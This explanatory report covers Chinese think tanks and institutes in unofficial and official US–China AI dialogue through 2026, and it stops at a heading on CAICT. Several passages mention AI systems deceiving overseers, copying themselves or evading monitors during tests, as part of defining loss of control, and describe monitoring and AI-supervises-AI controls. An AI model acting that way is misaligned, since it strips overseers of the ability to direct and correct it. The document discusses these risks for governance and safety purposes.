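# The Center for China and Globalization and other Chinese organisations in international AI dialogue

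## Official and unofficial AI talks, and the Chinese bodies that take part

The Center for China and Globalization (CCG) is a think tank in Beijing. Wang Huiyao and Miao Lu founded it in 2008 and describe it as non-governmental. It brings foreign and Chinese officials, scholars and business leaders together on many subjects, including artificial intelligence. Foreigners who want to discuss AI with Chinese counterparts can also approach a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, an AI safety organisation, a research institute under the industry ministry, or a diplomatic body attached to the foreign ministry. Foreign governments can talk to the Chinese government directly. These counterparts differ a good deal in technical knowledge and closeness to the state, so a foreign foundation, laboratory or ministry with limited time has to choose among them.

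Diplomats classify such meetings by who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments. Track II means unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and other private experts, none of whom can commit a government. In Track 1.5, serving officials take part informally alongside private experts. The same question, such as how to test a powerful AI model before its release, can come up on all three tracks, but the answers carry different weight.

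### What an unofficial meeting can and cannot do

In an unofficial meeting, a private expert can test a proposal and drop it if the other side objects, and no government has to defend it afterwards. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, identified subjects that Americans and Chinese could discuss in this way without giving away sensitive information, including risk assessment before a model's release, outside audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and "red lines" that no developer should cross. They also saw such meetings as a possible step towards new institutions, such as an AI counterpart to the UN's climate science panel.

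Some of that list has since reached the official agenda. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, named the testing of advanced models before release as a subject for government talks with China. This is weak evidence of Track II influence, because officials could have found the idea in many other places. Guest and Williams had taken it from a 2023 survey in which experts already largely agreed on it.

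Unofficial talks also help the two sides agree on what terms mean, or at least notice that they have not agreed. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy, describes several expert discussions that its writer attended in the months around the first official US–China meeting on AI in 2024. American experts at these discussions wanted to know whether China took "existential risks" seriously. The newsletter explained the phrase as the use of AI to control or make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Many people in AI safety also use it for humans losing control of an AI system, so two delegations could promise to prevent existential risk and mean different things by it.

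Most of the Chinese experts in those discussions cared more about China's right to develop AI and the limits of US export controls. Some thought China had already overtaken the United States in regulation, because Chinese companies had long been legally required to carry out watermarking and safety evaluations, while Congress had passed no comparable law. The Americans also asked whether China's preference for the United Nations would keep it out of negotiations that began elsewhere, such as the British-led summits that started at Bletchley Park. Diplomats tend to avoid answering such questions on the record, because the answers would reveal their negotiating positions.

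Talks can also be used to pass messages. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, received two private Americans, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman. According to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Wang told them that the two countries should keep AI under human control and work out globally applicable rules together. The state news agency published the remarks within hours, so Wang was plainly addressing a wider audience. Messages passed more quietly leave less of a record, and outsiders can seldom tell whether they were received.

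Track II meetings do not commit governments. Participants cannot change an export rule, order a laboratory to share test results or answer a hotline in a crisis. Ideas from the meetings take effect only if officials later adopt them.

The talks also have drawbacks, and Guest and Williams concentrate on two. The first is proliferation, meaning the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with offensive or dual-use abilities. Sharing some safety techniques carries this risk. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it easier to steer, which reduces accidents but also makes the model more useful to a rival. The second is the unintended disclosure of what a country's systems can do. Participants can hardly discuss where laboratories are investing without hinting at these capabilities. Guest and Williams also note a political complaint in Washington that the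 United States has to make concessions to China merely to get a dialogue.

### Five Chinese organisations

Five organisations recur in accounts of unofficial AI talks with China.

| Organisation | Type of body | Whom it answers to | Main role in AI dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCG | Think tank, self-described as non-governmental | Its own leadership; observers dispute how independent it is | Convenes officials, scholars and business leaders, with AI as one topic among many |
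| Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) | University think tank, established in 2018 | Tsinghua University, a state university | Track II talks on AI and international security, notably with the Brookings Institution in Washington |
| Concordia AI | Beijing organisation working on AI safety | Its own management | Links Chinese and foreign safety experts and publishes surveys of the field |
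| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Government research institute | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Supplies technical and regulatory expertise from within the state |
| Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) | Body for unofficial diplomacy | Affiliated with the foreign ministry | Hosts unofficial exchanges with foreign visitors |

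A foreign participant needs the third column to judge how much weight to give a Chinese counterpart's statements. A CAICT researcher who explains how a rule works is employed by an institute of a ministry that helps run AI policy. A Concordia AI researcher may know the safety literature better but has no ministry affiliation. A sixth body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), belongs to a network of Chinese institutions that serves as the counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

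### Geneva, and the gap that followed

Every one of these channels stands beside an official record, which is short. The first government-to-government talks on AI between China and the United States took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese delegation. As Geopolitechs reported, the delegation also included:

- the Ministry of Science and Technology
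- the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning body
- the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content and AI services
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Communist Party's foreign affairs office

The foreign ministry's American desk led the Chinese side, although the ministry's arms control department normally negotiates on global AI governance. The newsletter's author argued that this choice showed China treated the meeting mainly as part of its relations with the United States, much as it had treated climate talks. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side. They brought senior technology officials, including Seth Center, the acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, for a specialist discussion of risk.

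The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules. American officials complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials objected to US restrictions on their AI sector. Both sides still called the talks constructive and said they wanted to continue. The newsletter's author called the result a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but considered it a success that the two governments had discussed the subject calmly at all.

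Two of the five organisations are connected to the state through ministries on the Geneva list. CPIFA's ministry led the delegation, and CAICT's ministry was part of it. CCG, CISS and Concordia AI have no such formal link to the talks, though their people may have personal ones. Besides its talks with the United States, China held a government dialogue on AI with the United Kingdom in May 2025.

More than two years passed before Chinese and American officials held another AI dialogue. The one result in between came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Many observers expected the safety talks to restart after Donald Trump returned to office. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the new administration showed little enthusiasm, and the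 two governments focused on chip exports and computing power.

### The agreements of 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 led to the restart. On 19 May Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, and the American account came out in television interviews. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails", but that they were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing. Bessent was more definite on CNBC, describing a protocol on best practices to keep the most capable models away from non-state actors.

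Little was public over the summer. When reporters asked about rumoured talks on 7 September, Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, said only that the two sides were in communication on AI, according to the Chinese-language Xinhua report *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (新华网, 2026).

Officials then discussed AI as part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the negotiators left chip export controls out of that discussion and that Chinese officials had not yet said whether they accepted the proposal. Four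 days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism.

Acceptance followed within the week. Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and the two sides published eight points of consensus. Under the seventh, according to the Chinese text in 深圳新闻网's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the countries would set up an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, hold its next round in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The words "next round" imply that Chinese officials counted the New York exchange as the first. Separately, the two militaries agreed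 to sign a memorandum on crisis communication soon.

The two governments described the new body differently. White House officials called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses the ordinary word for AI throughout.

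At a foreign ministry briefing on 28 September, a foreign journalist suggested that a narrow arrangement on safety and alerts looked more like the American approach than the broad multilateral one China had favoured. Guo did not address the comparison. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that he said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to keep talking with the United States through the government dialogue.

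It is less clear who now speaks for China in that dialogue. The foreign ministry led in Geneva, but a vice premier with an economic brief led in New York, and the commerce ministry announced the result. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. According to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, Mao Ning advised the reporter to ask the Chinese department in charge, without naming it. The answer suggests that responsibility for the dialogue had moved out of the foreign ministry, probably to the officials who run the trade talks. If so, an unofficial body with good access to diplomats may have less access to the people who prepare the AI dialogue than it had in 2024.

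### The round planned for November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what the Americans wanted from the next round. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and that he said Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. A week later, no official statement had yet explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

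Trump and Xi met on 19 November alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, three days after the US government tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

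The next day, Bessent gave a firmer account, reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. That would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But his wording shifted during the interview from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", and the second phrase excludes much of what armed forces do with AI. The account also comes only from Bessent, and no agreed text is public.

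It is unclear whether the separate November round took place. A search of public reports up to early December 2026 found no date, delegate list or statement of results for it. The officials may still have met. They had discussed AI during a trade negotiation in September, and could have done so again alongside the Shenzhen summit without calling it a round. The Brookings Institution scheduled an online discussion for 23 November on how the two governments were moving forward with the dialogue and the incident channel, so outside specialists still regarded both as under way. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

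## What CCG does on AI, and the case for working with it

In its profile in di Carlo's *EU–China relations at a crossroads, Vol. IV* (2025), CCG lists its subjects as globalisation, global governance, trade, international relations and migration. It does not list AI, although it contributed a paper on AI to the same volume. Its other work on AI consists of some articles and remarks by its president, and sessions at conferences on other subjects.

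### Size, status and money

Most of the available figures on CCG come from CCG. It reports having more than 100 full-time researchers and staff and more than ten branches and overseas representatives, and publishing more than ten books a year. It also reports ranking 64th worldwide in the 2020 Global Go To Think Tank Index. According to its profile, "relevant state authorities" regularly consider its recommendations, but the profile doesn't name any of these authorities or recommendations.

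Wang Huiyao, CCG's president and co-founder, and Tang Min, a vice chairman, are both former counsellors to the State Council, China's cabinet. Counsellors advise the government, so both men once had an official way to put forward their ideas. Miao Lu, the other co-founder, is secretary-general.

CCG has special consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which lets non-governmental organisations attend certain UN meetings and submit statements. The status is a real credential but weak evidence of independence, because the Chinese People's Association for Friendship with Foreign Countries (CPAFFC), a state-backed body for people-to-people diplomacy, also has it, at a higher level. CPAFFC's president said so at a forum the two organisations held together, according to CCG's *Transcript* (2023).

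A search found no independent account of CCG's core funding. Its other known income includes a share of an EU grant, a fee charged for its April 2026 forum and sales of places at a luncheon the following month. The 2023 forum also had support from Germany's Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF) in Hong Kong, and a think tank belonging to China's state foreign-languages publisher. CUSEF (2025) also lists itself as co-organiser of CCG's main forum in May 2025. None of this shows how much each backer paid or who covers CCG's salaries, so a foreign partner would have to ask CCG.

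The state bodies also took part in the 2023 programme. Gao Anming, deputy head of the publisher, told the opening session that he hoped CCG would help spread China's voice of friendly cooperation. This would not surprise critics who link CCG to the United Front, but many Chinese conferences open with speeches like this.

### What Wang Huiyao has argued

Shortly after the Geneva talks of May 2024, Wang argued for US–China cooperation in a South China Morning Post column, which the newsletter The East is Read summarised and reproduced in *Henry Huiyao Wang*. AI was the third topic, after wars and climate change, and took up two paragraphs. Wang wanted the two countries to work together on international norms and standards for developing and deploying AI, and suggested bilateral agreements on ethics and safety protocols. He did not specify which systems such agreements would cover or how each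 side would verify the other's compliance.

At a CCG event in Munich in February 2026, Jude Blanchette, a China specialist at the American research organisation RAND, asked Wang how China and the United States would regulate AI over the next five or ten years, and whether there was room for a multilateral regime. According to CCG's *Transcript* (2026), Wang spent most of his answer on Chinese investment abroad and the movement of talent. He then agreed that AI was "very dangerous" and called for an "AI Global Council" and an "AI WTO", so that countries could regulate the technology before it got out of control.

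The World Trade Organization has binding rules, a dispute procedure and long negotiations for new members. Wang did not say which of these an AI body should copy, or whether it would deal with trade in AI products or with the safety of the models, which are very different jobs. The session was running out of time, so his answer may not fully reflect his thinking, but it is his most specific recent proposal on AI found in a search.

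Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations and a former US Trade Representative, answered next. He expected the two economies to separate in selected areas and said the United States would probably not give China its best chips. He thought AI would be one of the hardest areas in which to decide what to separate.

### AI at the Beijing forums

AI is a modest part of CCG's forums. The tentative agenda for November 2025, in The East is Read's *Register for the 10th China Global Think Tank Innovation Forum*, had one 75-minute roundtable that covered AI along with climate change and supply chains. A separate day for young leaders included a workshop on people working alongside machines and a session on using AI for global problems. These subjects are reasonable for a general audience but not closely related to testing advanced models.

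The April 2026 forum had no session on AI alone. Its China–US session covered technology, trade and climate, according to The East is Read's *Register Now for the 12th China and Globalization Forum*. The guest list included ambassadors, former trade officials, company executives and university scholars. Two of the guests work on AI governance: Renata Dwan of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva, and Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College.

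Three American specialists nevertheless used the forum to talk about one of the gravest risks from frontier AI. Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy came to China for six days as private experts. Their subject was loss of control, meaning that AI systems become too autonomous and capable for people to oversee and correct reliably. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe what each of them brought:

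- Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint.
- Elmgren explained technical controls, including layered monitoring, research into the inner workings of models, and the use of AI to help supervise other AI.
- Kelly presented a warning method adapted from intelligence work, in which analysts look for early signs of a danger before it becomes a crisis.

This is the best outside evidence that CCG is useful on frontier AI. Two of the three had worked on AI or technology policy in the US government, Kelly at the National Security Council and Beall at the Pentagon. Kelly also sat on the China–US roundtable, whose members included Zhang Xiaoyan, vice president of a research centre under China's industry ministry. Da Wei, the director of CISS, spoke at the forum's opening roundtable, so a visitor to CCG may meet people from the other Chinese organisations.

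The account is still not an assessment of CCG. The three Americans also presented at Fudan University's Shanghai Forum on the same trip, and they praise the private conversations in both cities without saying which ones CCG made possible. They left convinced there was a basis for structured dialogue and planned to continue at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July.

CCG staff also spent nearly ten days in the United States in April 2026, visiting think tanks across the political spectrum and attending a large business summit, according to Pekingnology's *Prospects for China-U.S. relations and Insights from Recent Visit to U.S*. The notice mentions no meeting on AI. CCG had earlier held a roundtable in Washington with nearly 30 experts, including some from RAND, the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations, according to ANKASAM's *CCG Holds High-Level Expert Dialogue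 on China-US Relations*. The opening session was on "human insecurity".

A limited search of public material found no recurring Track II series on AI at CCG, though CCG may hold such meetings privately. Judging by that material, a foreign expert can speak at a CCG forum but cannot join a standing group that returns to the same AI questions every few months.

### The Munich side events

The Munich Security Conference is an annual gathering of political leaders, officials and security experts in Germany. CCG says it is the only mainland Chinese institution that hosts an official side event there, although CISS also holds meetings in Munich. Benedikt Franke, the conference's chief executive, opened the 2026 side event by calling Wang a "loyal friend of the conference" who had kept coming when criticism of China was harsh. He was praising CCG as a host and did not mention AI.

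The 2025 event was a lunch on China's prospects. Pekingnology's *Transcript* lists Froman and Xue among the speakers, along with:

- Graham Allison, the Harvard scholar of US–China rivalry
- Arancha González Laya, a former Spanish foreign minister
- Aminata Touré, a former prime minister of Senegal
- Danilo Türk, a former president of Slovenia
- Yao Yang, a Peking University economist

Xue had just come from the AI summit in Paris, and Wang introduced him as an expert on AI and invited him to speak about technology. Xue instead spoke about China's next Five-Year Plan, which he had expected to be his topic, and mentioned AI only as something to spread through the economy.

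The other remarks on AI were brief. Yao said that four Chinese universities were among the world's top ten institutions for AI publications, and that people worried automation would replace too many workers. González Laya included AI among the fields in which countries need somewhere to cooperate, and said she would watch how much China was ready to contribute. Wang suggested that DeepSeek, the cheap and openly available Chinese model, could help African countries. Nobody asked Xue about controlling advanced systems. The guests had come to discuss China's economy and Donald Trump, so AI safety was unlikely to come up.

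The 2026 event was about the security of global value chains, the networks of companies in different countries that together make a product. The speaker list was again impressive, with Britain's deputy national security adviser, officials from two US government agencies, two senior colonels from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences, and the editors of the Financial Times and Foreign Affairs. That list would make this a Track 1.5 meeting, but the British and American officials do not speak in the transcript. AI governance came up only near the end, when Blanchette asked his question.

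### The European exchanges and the 2025 paper

CCG's most regular foreign platform is the EU & China Think-Tank Exchanges, a project which the European Union funds and the European Policy Centre in Brussels coordinates. CCG shares in the grant as a co-beneficiary, alongside the Egmont Institute in Belgium and the Elcano Royal Institute in Spain, and is the only Chinese organisation to do so. The Chinese foreign ministry's think tank, institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and two universities take part as contributors.

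The project had held its 30th event by December 2025 and was starting a new two-year cycle. CCG therefore meets European specialists regularly without having to arrange each meeting from scratch. Fabian Zuleeg, who heads the European Policy Centre, told CCG's 2023 forum that their cooperation had been "extremely productive". He was thanking CCG as its guest, but the partnership did continue into the new cycle. The volume carries a disclaimer that EU funding is not an endorsement of what participants write.

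Di Carlo collects twelve papers from the project, one Chinese and one European on each of six subjects. The editors changed little, so CCG's paper on AI governance, national security and cross-border data is a fair guide to its thinking. It is the only one of the twelve without a named author, so a reader who wanted to discuss it would not know whom at CCG to ask.

The argument begins with TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. CCG accepts that governments have reason to worry about an algorithm that outsiders cannot inspect, since someone could use it to manipulate opinion. But the large American platforms are opaque too. If regulators single out one company because of its nationality, CCG argues, they make oversight political and leave the same risk in place elsewhere. It concludes that the main problem is the unequal application of rules, and makes six recommendations:

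1. International organisations should write standards for auditing algorithms. Auditors would test what an algorithm does, including how it distributes content and handles bias, without seeing the company's code. Companies that passed would receive a certificate.
2. Countries should recognise each other's data protection rules where these give equivalent protection, even if the laws differ. Certified companies could then move data across borders without repeated reviews, much as they can under an existing APEC privacy scheme.
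3. Governments should support technical methods that reduce the need to share raw data. One is federated learning, in which several parties train a model together while each keeps its own data.
4. The United Nations or another international organisation should host a permanent "Global Digital Cooperation Council", which could mediate disputes and coordinate work on data, cybersecurity and AI ethics.
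5. Security reviews should use the same procedures and standards of evidence for every company, whatever its nationality.
6. Multilateral institutions should have a larger role in setting digital rules and settling disagreements over them.

The second and third proposals are practical and build on what already exists. The fifth is harder for a Chinese organisation to press, because China keeps the main American social media platforms out of its own market. The paper does not discuss this, but Froman raised it at CCG's table in Munich two months later, when he told Wang that China blocked American platforms and access to its data.

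Very little of the paper concerns frontier AI. By "AI" CCG mostly means the systems that choose which video a user sees next. It does not discuss testing powerful models before release, their possible use in making weapons, loss of control, or what governments should tell each other after an accident. The editors had asked contributors on this subject whether the EU and China could cooperate on frontier AI, and the German institute MERICS addressed that question in the accompanying European paper. CCG's first recommendation comes closest to the topic. The kind of audit it proposes might also work for frontier models, since outside testers can examine a model's behaviour without access to its code, but CCG does not make the connection.

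### Why work with CCG

The main argument for working with CCG is the range of people it can bring together. Its May 2025 forum drew more than 300 people from nearly 60 countries, according to CCG's own article, excerpted in CPNN's *300 Participants from 60 Countries Attend Annual Forum of China and Globalization*. That figure may be too high, but the published transcripts confirm that well-known foreigners attend and that several return every year. Someone with evidence about loss of control of AI could present it to ambassadors, business leaders and former officials in a single day. Many of them would never attend a technical workshop on AI safety, and some will be asked for advice when their governments decide what to do.

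CCG also publishes long English transcripts of many discussions, so people who were not invited don't have to rely on a communiqué. They can see, for example, that Xue passed over AI in 2025 and that Froman disagreed with Wang in 2026. The record has gaps. The 2025 Munich transcript came from an audio recording that the speakers had not reviewed, and the Chinese officials' speeches from the 2023 forum appear only in Chinese. A foreign partner with a tentative proposal should ask for a private session rather than raise it in a public discussion. CCG can run one, as it did with a closed meeting on the war in Ukraine at its April 2026 forum.

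CCG's breadth became more useful in 2026, when the US and Chinese governments began to discuss AI within their trade talks. The guest list for its April forum included two former vice ministers of commerce and a former head of the commerce ministry's American department, though not all had confirmed. Retired officials know how the ministry negotiates and probably still know people there, though they cannot speak for it. At the Munich event in February, seven months before the New York talks, Allison pointed out that Scott Bessent and He Lifeng were preparing the year's US–China diplomacy.

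## The case for other partners: CISS, Concordia AI, CAICT and CPIFA

### CISS and its dialogue with Brookings

More than 40 Chinese and American specialists met in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026 to discuss, among other things, what each side means by losing control of an AI system. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution hosted the meeting, the 14th round of a Track II dialogue they began in October 2019, when few diplomats were working on AI.

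Tsinghua set up CISS in November 2018. Its director is Da Wei, a professor of international relations, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has long been its most senior figure. The centre does research for the foreign, science and finance ministries, according to CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026). Some officials therefore have a reason to read its work, though its scholars cannot speak for them.

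The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation fund the dialogue, and the teams meet in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. At a January 2025 webinar, published as Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), five participants explained how the dialogue works. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks while at Brookings, had worried that the US and China would each build up military AI in response to the other, without knowing what the other intended. He also thought rules worked out between the two leading powers could later spread to other countries, as he believed had happened with nuclear weapons.

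The teams published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on subjects including how AI systems fail. Meserole considered these especially valuable. If American planners think that Chinese engineers don't understand the failures, they will expect China to deploy unsafe systems quickly, and will be tempted to cut corners to keep up. The memos weakened the case for cutting corners by showing each team that the other knew about the problems.

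The teams also used war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an accident could have been either country's fault, so that nobody had to defend their own government. When the teams met in person, she put Chinese and American players on the same side. The two teams also took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider learned from their choices which dangers each team feared most.

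### What the dialogue has produced

By April 2024 the teams had agreed that weapons using AI should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed the nuclear principle in Lima that November. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense who leads the American team, told the Brookings webinar that the participants were proud of this. The timing suggests that the dialogue may have influenced the presidents, but Kahl offered no evidence that it had, and officials could have reached the idea on their own.

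The glossary is easier for an outsider to check. Each team wrote its own definitions, rather than trying to agree on shared ones, so that readers could see where the two sides differed. The American team published its first set in August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). The glossary defines loss of control as a situation in which humans are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system", for example because the system can deceive them or copy itself. It defines an existential risk as an event that would permanently harm at least a fifth of the world's population, or immediately make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable.

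That second definition would have helped the experts who discussed existential risk around the 2024 Geneva talks, because it covers harm on this scale from any cause. The definitions have no official force, and the American team says government policy will supersede them.

The dialogue has also moved towards frontier AI. At the 2025 webinar, Ryan Hass of Brookings said his Chinese colleagues had seemed more sceptical about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities. Lu Chuanying, a fellow at CISS, did not expect the current technical approach to produce it. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, replied that Chinese scientists disagreed fiercely about this. Within a year, the teams were spending much of their time on loss of control over AI.

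### The February 2026 round in Munich

The Munich round followed one in Dubai three months earlier. In Dubai, participants discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and worked through exercises on non-state actors who threaten national security and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to CISS (2025). In Munich, they returned to risk tiers, loss of control and misuse by non-state actors, CISS (2026) reported. They also discussed biological and nuclear security, and alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

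This work on terms would help two governments that promise to alert each other when an AI system gets out of control. They would have to decide whether "out of control" includes a model that evades its monitors during a test, or only one that its operators can no longer stop. They would also need a shared scale of severity, or one side would report every minor fault while the other reported only disasters. Seven months after the Munich round, the governments faced these questions when they agreed to set up an incident channel.

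The Munich meeting also covered misuse by non-state actors, which was the target of the protocol that Bessent described in May. The dialogue was therefore dealing with questions that officials soon faced. It is harder to say whether it influenced those officials, because many other people were also worried about such misuse. CISS listed the meeting's subjects but did not publish its conclusions, so outsiders can't tell how far the two teams agreed.

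The centre has since published proposals from its own scholars. In an essay written before Trump's May visit to Beijing, Xiao called for better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggested extending the Lima principle to other strategic weapons, and using Track II talks to identify which ones. Both essays appear in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). CISS can also bring useful people together in Beijing. On 18 May, three days after Trump's visit ended, it held a seminar on frontier AI with experts from CAICT and the Chinese military's National Defense University, among others, according to CISS's *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026).

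CISS's main limit as a partner is that its experts can tell foreigners little about China's actual military plans. Schneider pointed out at the webinar that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the American team was still waiting for comparable public statements from China. She added that nobody on the panel could speak directly for either military. Broader tensions also hinder the talks. Xiao said that new sanctions had made them harder and that progress had been limited. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Hass called progress "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing and others moving things forward a good deal.

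### CISS's talks with Europeans and with Carnegie

The day before the American round opened in Munich, CISS held a separate meeting there with more than 20 Chinese and European experts. Its partner was the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation that mediates in armed conflicts. CISS (2026) reports that the experts discussed how non-state actors might misuse advanced AI, whether openly released models make this easier, and how countries might monitor and report AI incidents. The meeting was the fifth round of a series that began in 2024.

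The earlier rounds focused on military AI. In one scenario, software that helps naval officers make decisions mistakes a civilian ship for a threat. The experts traced the danger to poor training data, the difficulty of automating such decisions, and the lack of a standard way for countries to communicate after a mistake. They recommended starting with technical problems such as bias and reliability, then exchanging information about incidents. They also wanted to slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical moments so officers would have time to think.

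These proposals are sensible, but European governments would still have to adopt them. The participants came from think tanks, international organisations, companies and universities. They recommended inviting defence and foreign policy officials as observers, which would bring the series closer to Track 1.5. A European ministry that wants to know how Chinese experts think about military AI could therefore ask to attend the existing series.

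CISS held a smaller meeting with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace online on 3 April 2025. Da Wei and Rick Waters, who directs Carnegie's China centre, chaired it. One session covered US–China competition and cooperation, and the other covered the spread of AI in developing countries. According to CISS (2025), the participants agreed that the two countries should coordinate more on AI safety standards and share their experience of regulation. They did not say which standards.

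### Concordia AI

A foreign laboratory or safety researcher may find Concordia AI a better match than a centre for security studies. Brian Tse, a former investment banker, founded and runs the organisation. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) describes it as independent, and SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, calls it a social enterprise, which usually means a body that earns money while pursuing a public purpose. A search found no statement of who funds Concordia AI, so a partner with strict rules on funding would have to ask.

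Concordia AI's English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, is valuable to anyone who follows Chinese AI policy but doesn't read Chinese. In September and October 2026, it covered a new version of China's AI safety framework, a regulator's warnings about loss of control, ByteDance's new safety department and expert drafts of an AI law. Concordia AI also publishes a long report on the state of AI safety in China, most recently in July 2026. A week after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, it published an account of how Chinese experts viewed the planned government dialogue. Foreign officials could use such reporting to prepare for talks without meeting anyone from Concordia AI.

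The organisation also evaluates frontier models. In May 2026 it reported that protection against misuse was improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after releasing a new version of its monitoring platform, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These results give Chinese and foreign researchers something specific to discuss, though any comparison of the two reports needs to account for how the new version changed the measurements.

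Concordia AI has held a forum every year since 2024 at Shanghai's World AI Conference, China's main AI event. The first forum shows the kind of meeting it can arrange. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, spoke about the shortcomings of current safety methods. According to Concordia AI, researchers from Berkeley, Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory then agreed that existing alignment techniques could not ensure that models were safe. A session on testing included Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute, and Meserole, by then head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading American AI companies. Meserole and Qiao Yu of the Shanghai laboratory both called for international cooperation on testing.

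Matt Sheehan of Carnegie proposed "safety in parallel" there because leaders might take a long time to agree on AI safety. Chinese and American experts would compare best practices, and each country would improve its own without first negotiating a treaty. The proposal fits Concordia AI's approach and relies on experts who can discuss testing and alignment in detail, many of whom Concordia AI knows. Bengio returned for the 2026 forum, where speakers discussed openly released models and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build more capable AI.

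Its staff also have foreign ties. Tse is affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Kwan Yee Ng, a senior manager, helped to write Bengio's first report and is listed as a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). She also manages Concordia AI's work with the United Nations and on Track II dialogues, according to Oxford AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*.

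Concordia AI's main limit is that it has no official role. A Shanghai government official opened its 2024 forum, so the authorities evidently accept its work. But it can't write Chinese rules, require companies to run tests or make commitments for a ministry. A foreign government could learn from it what Chinese experts think, but would need someone else to put an idea into practice.

### CAICT and the safety association

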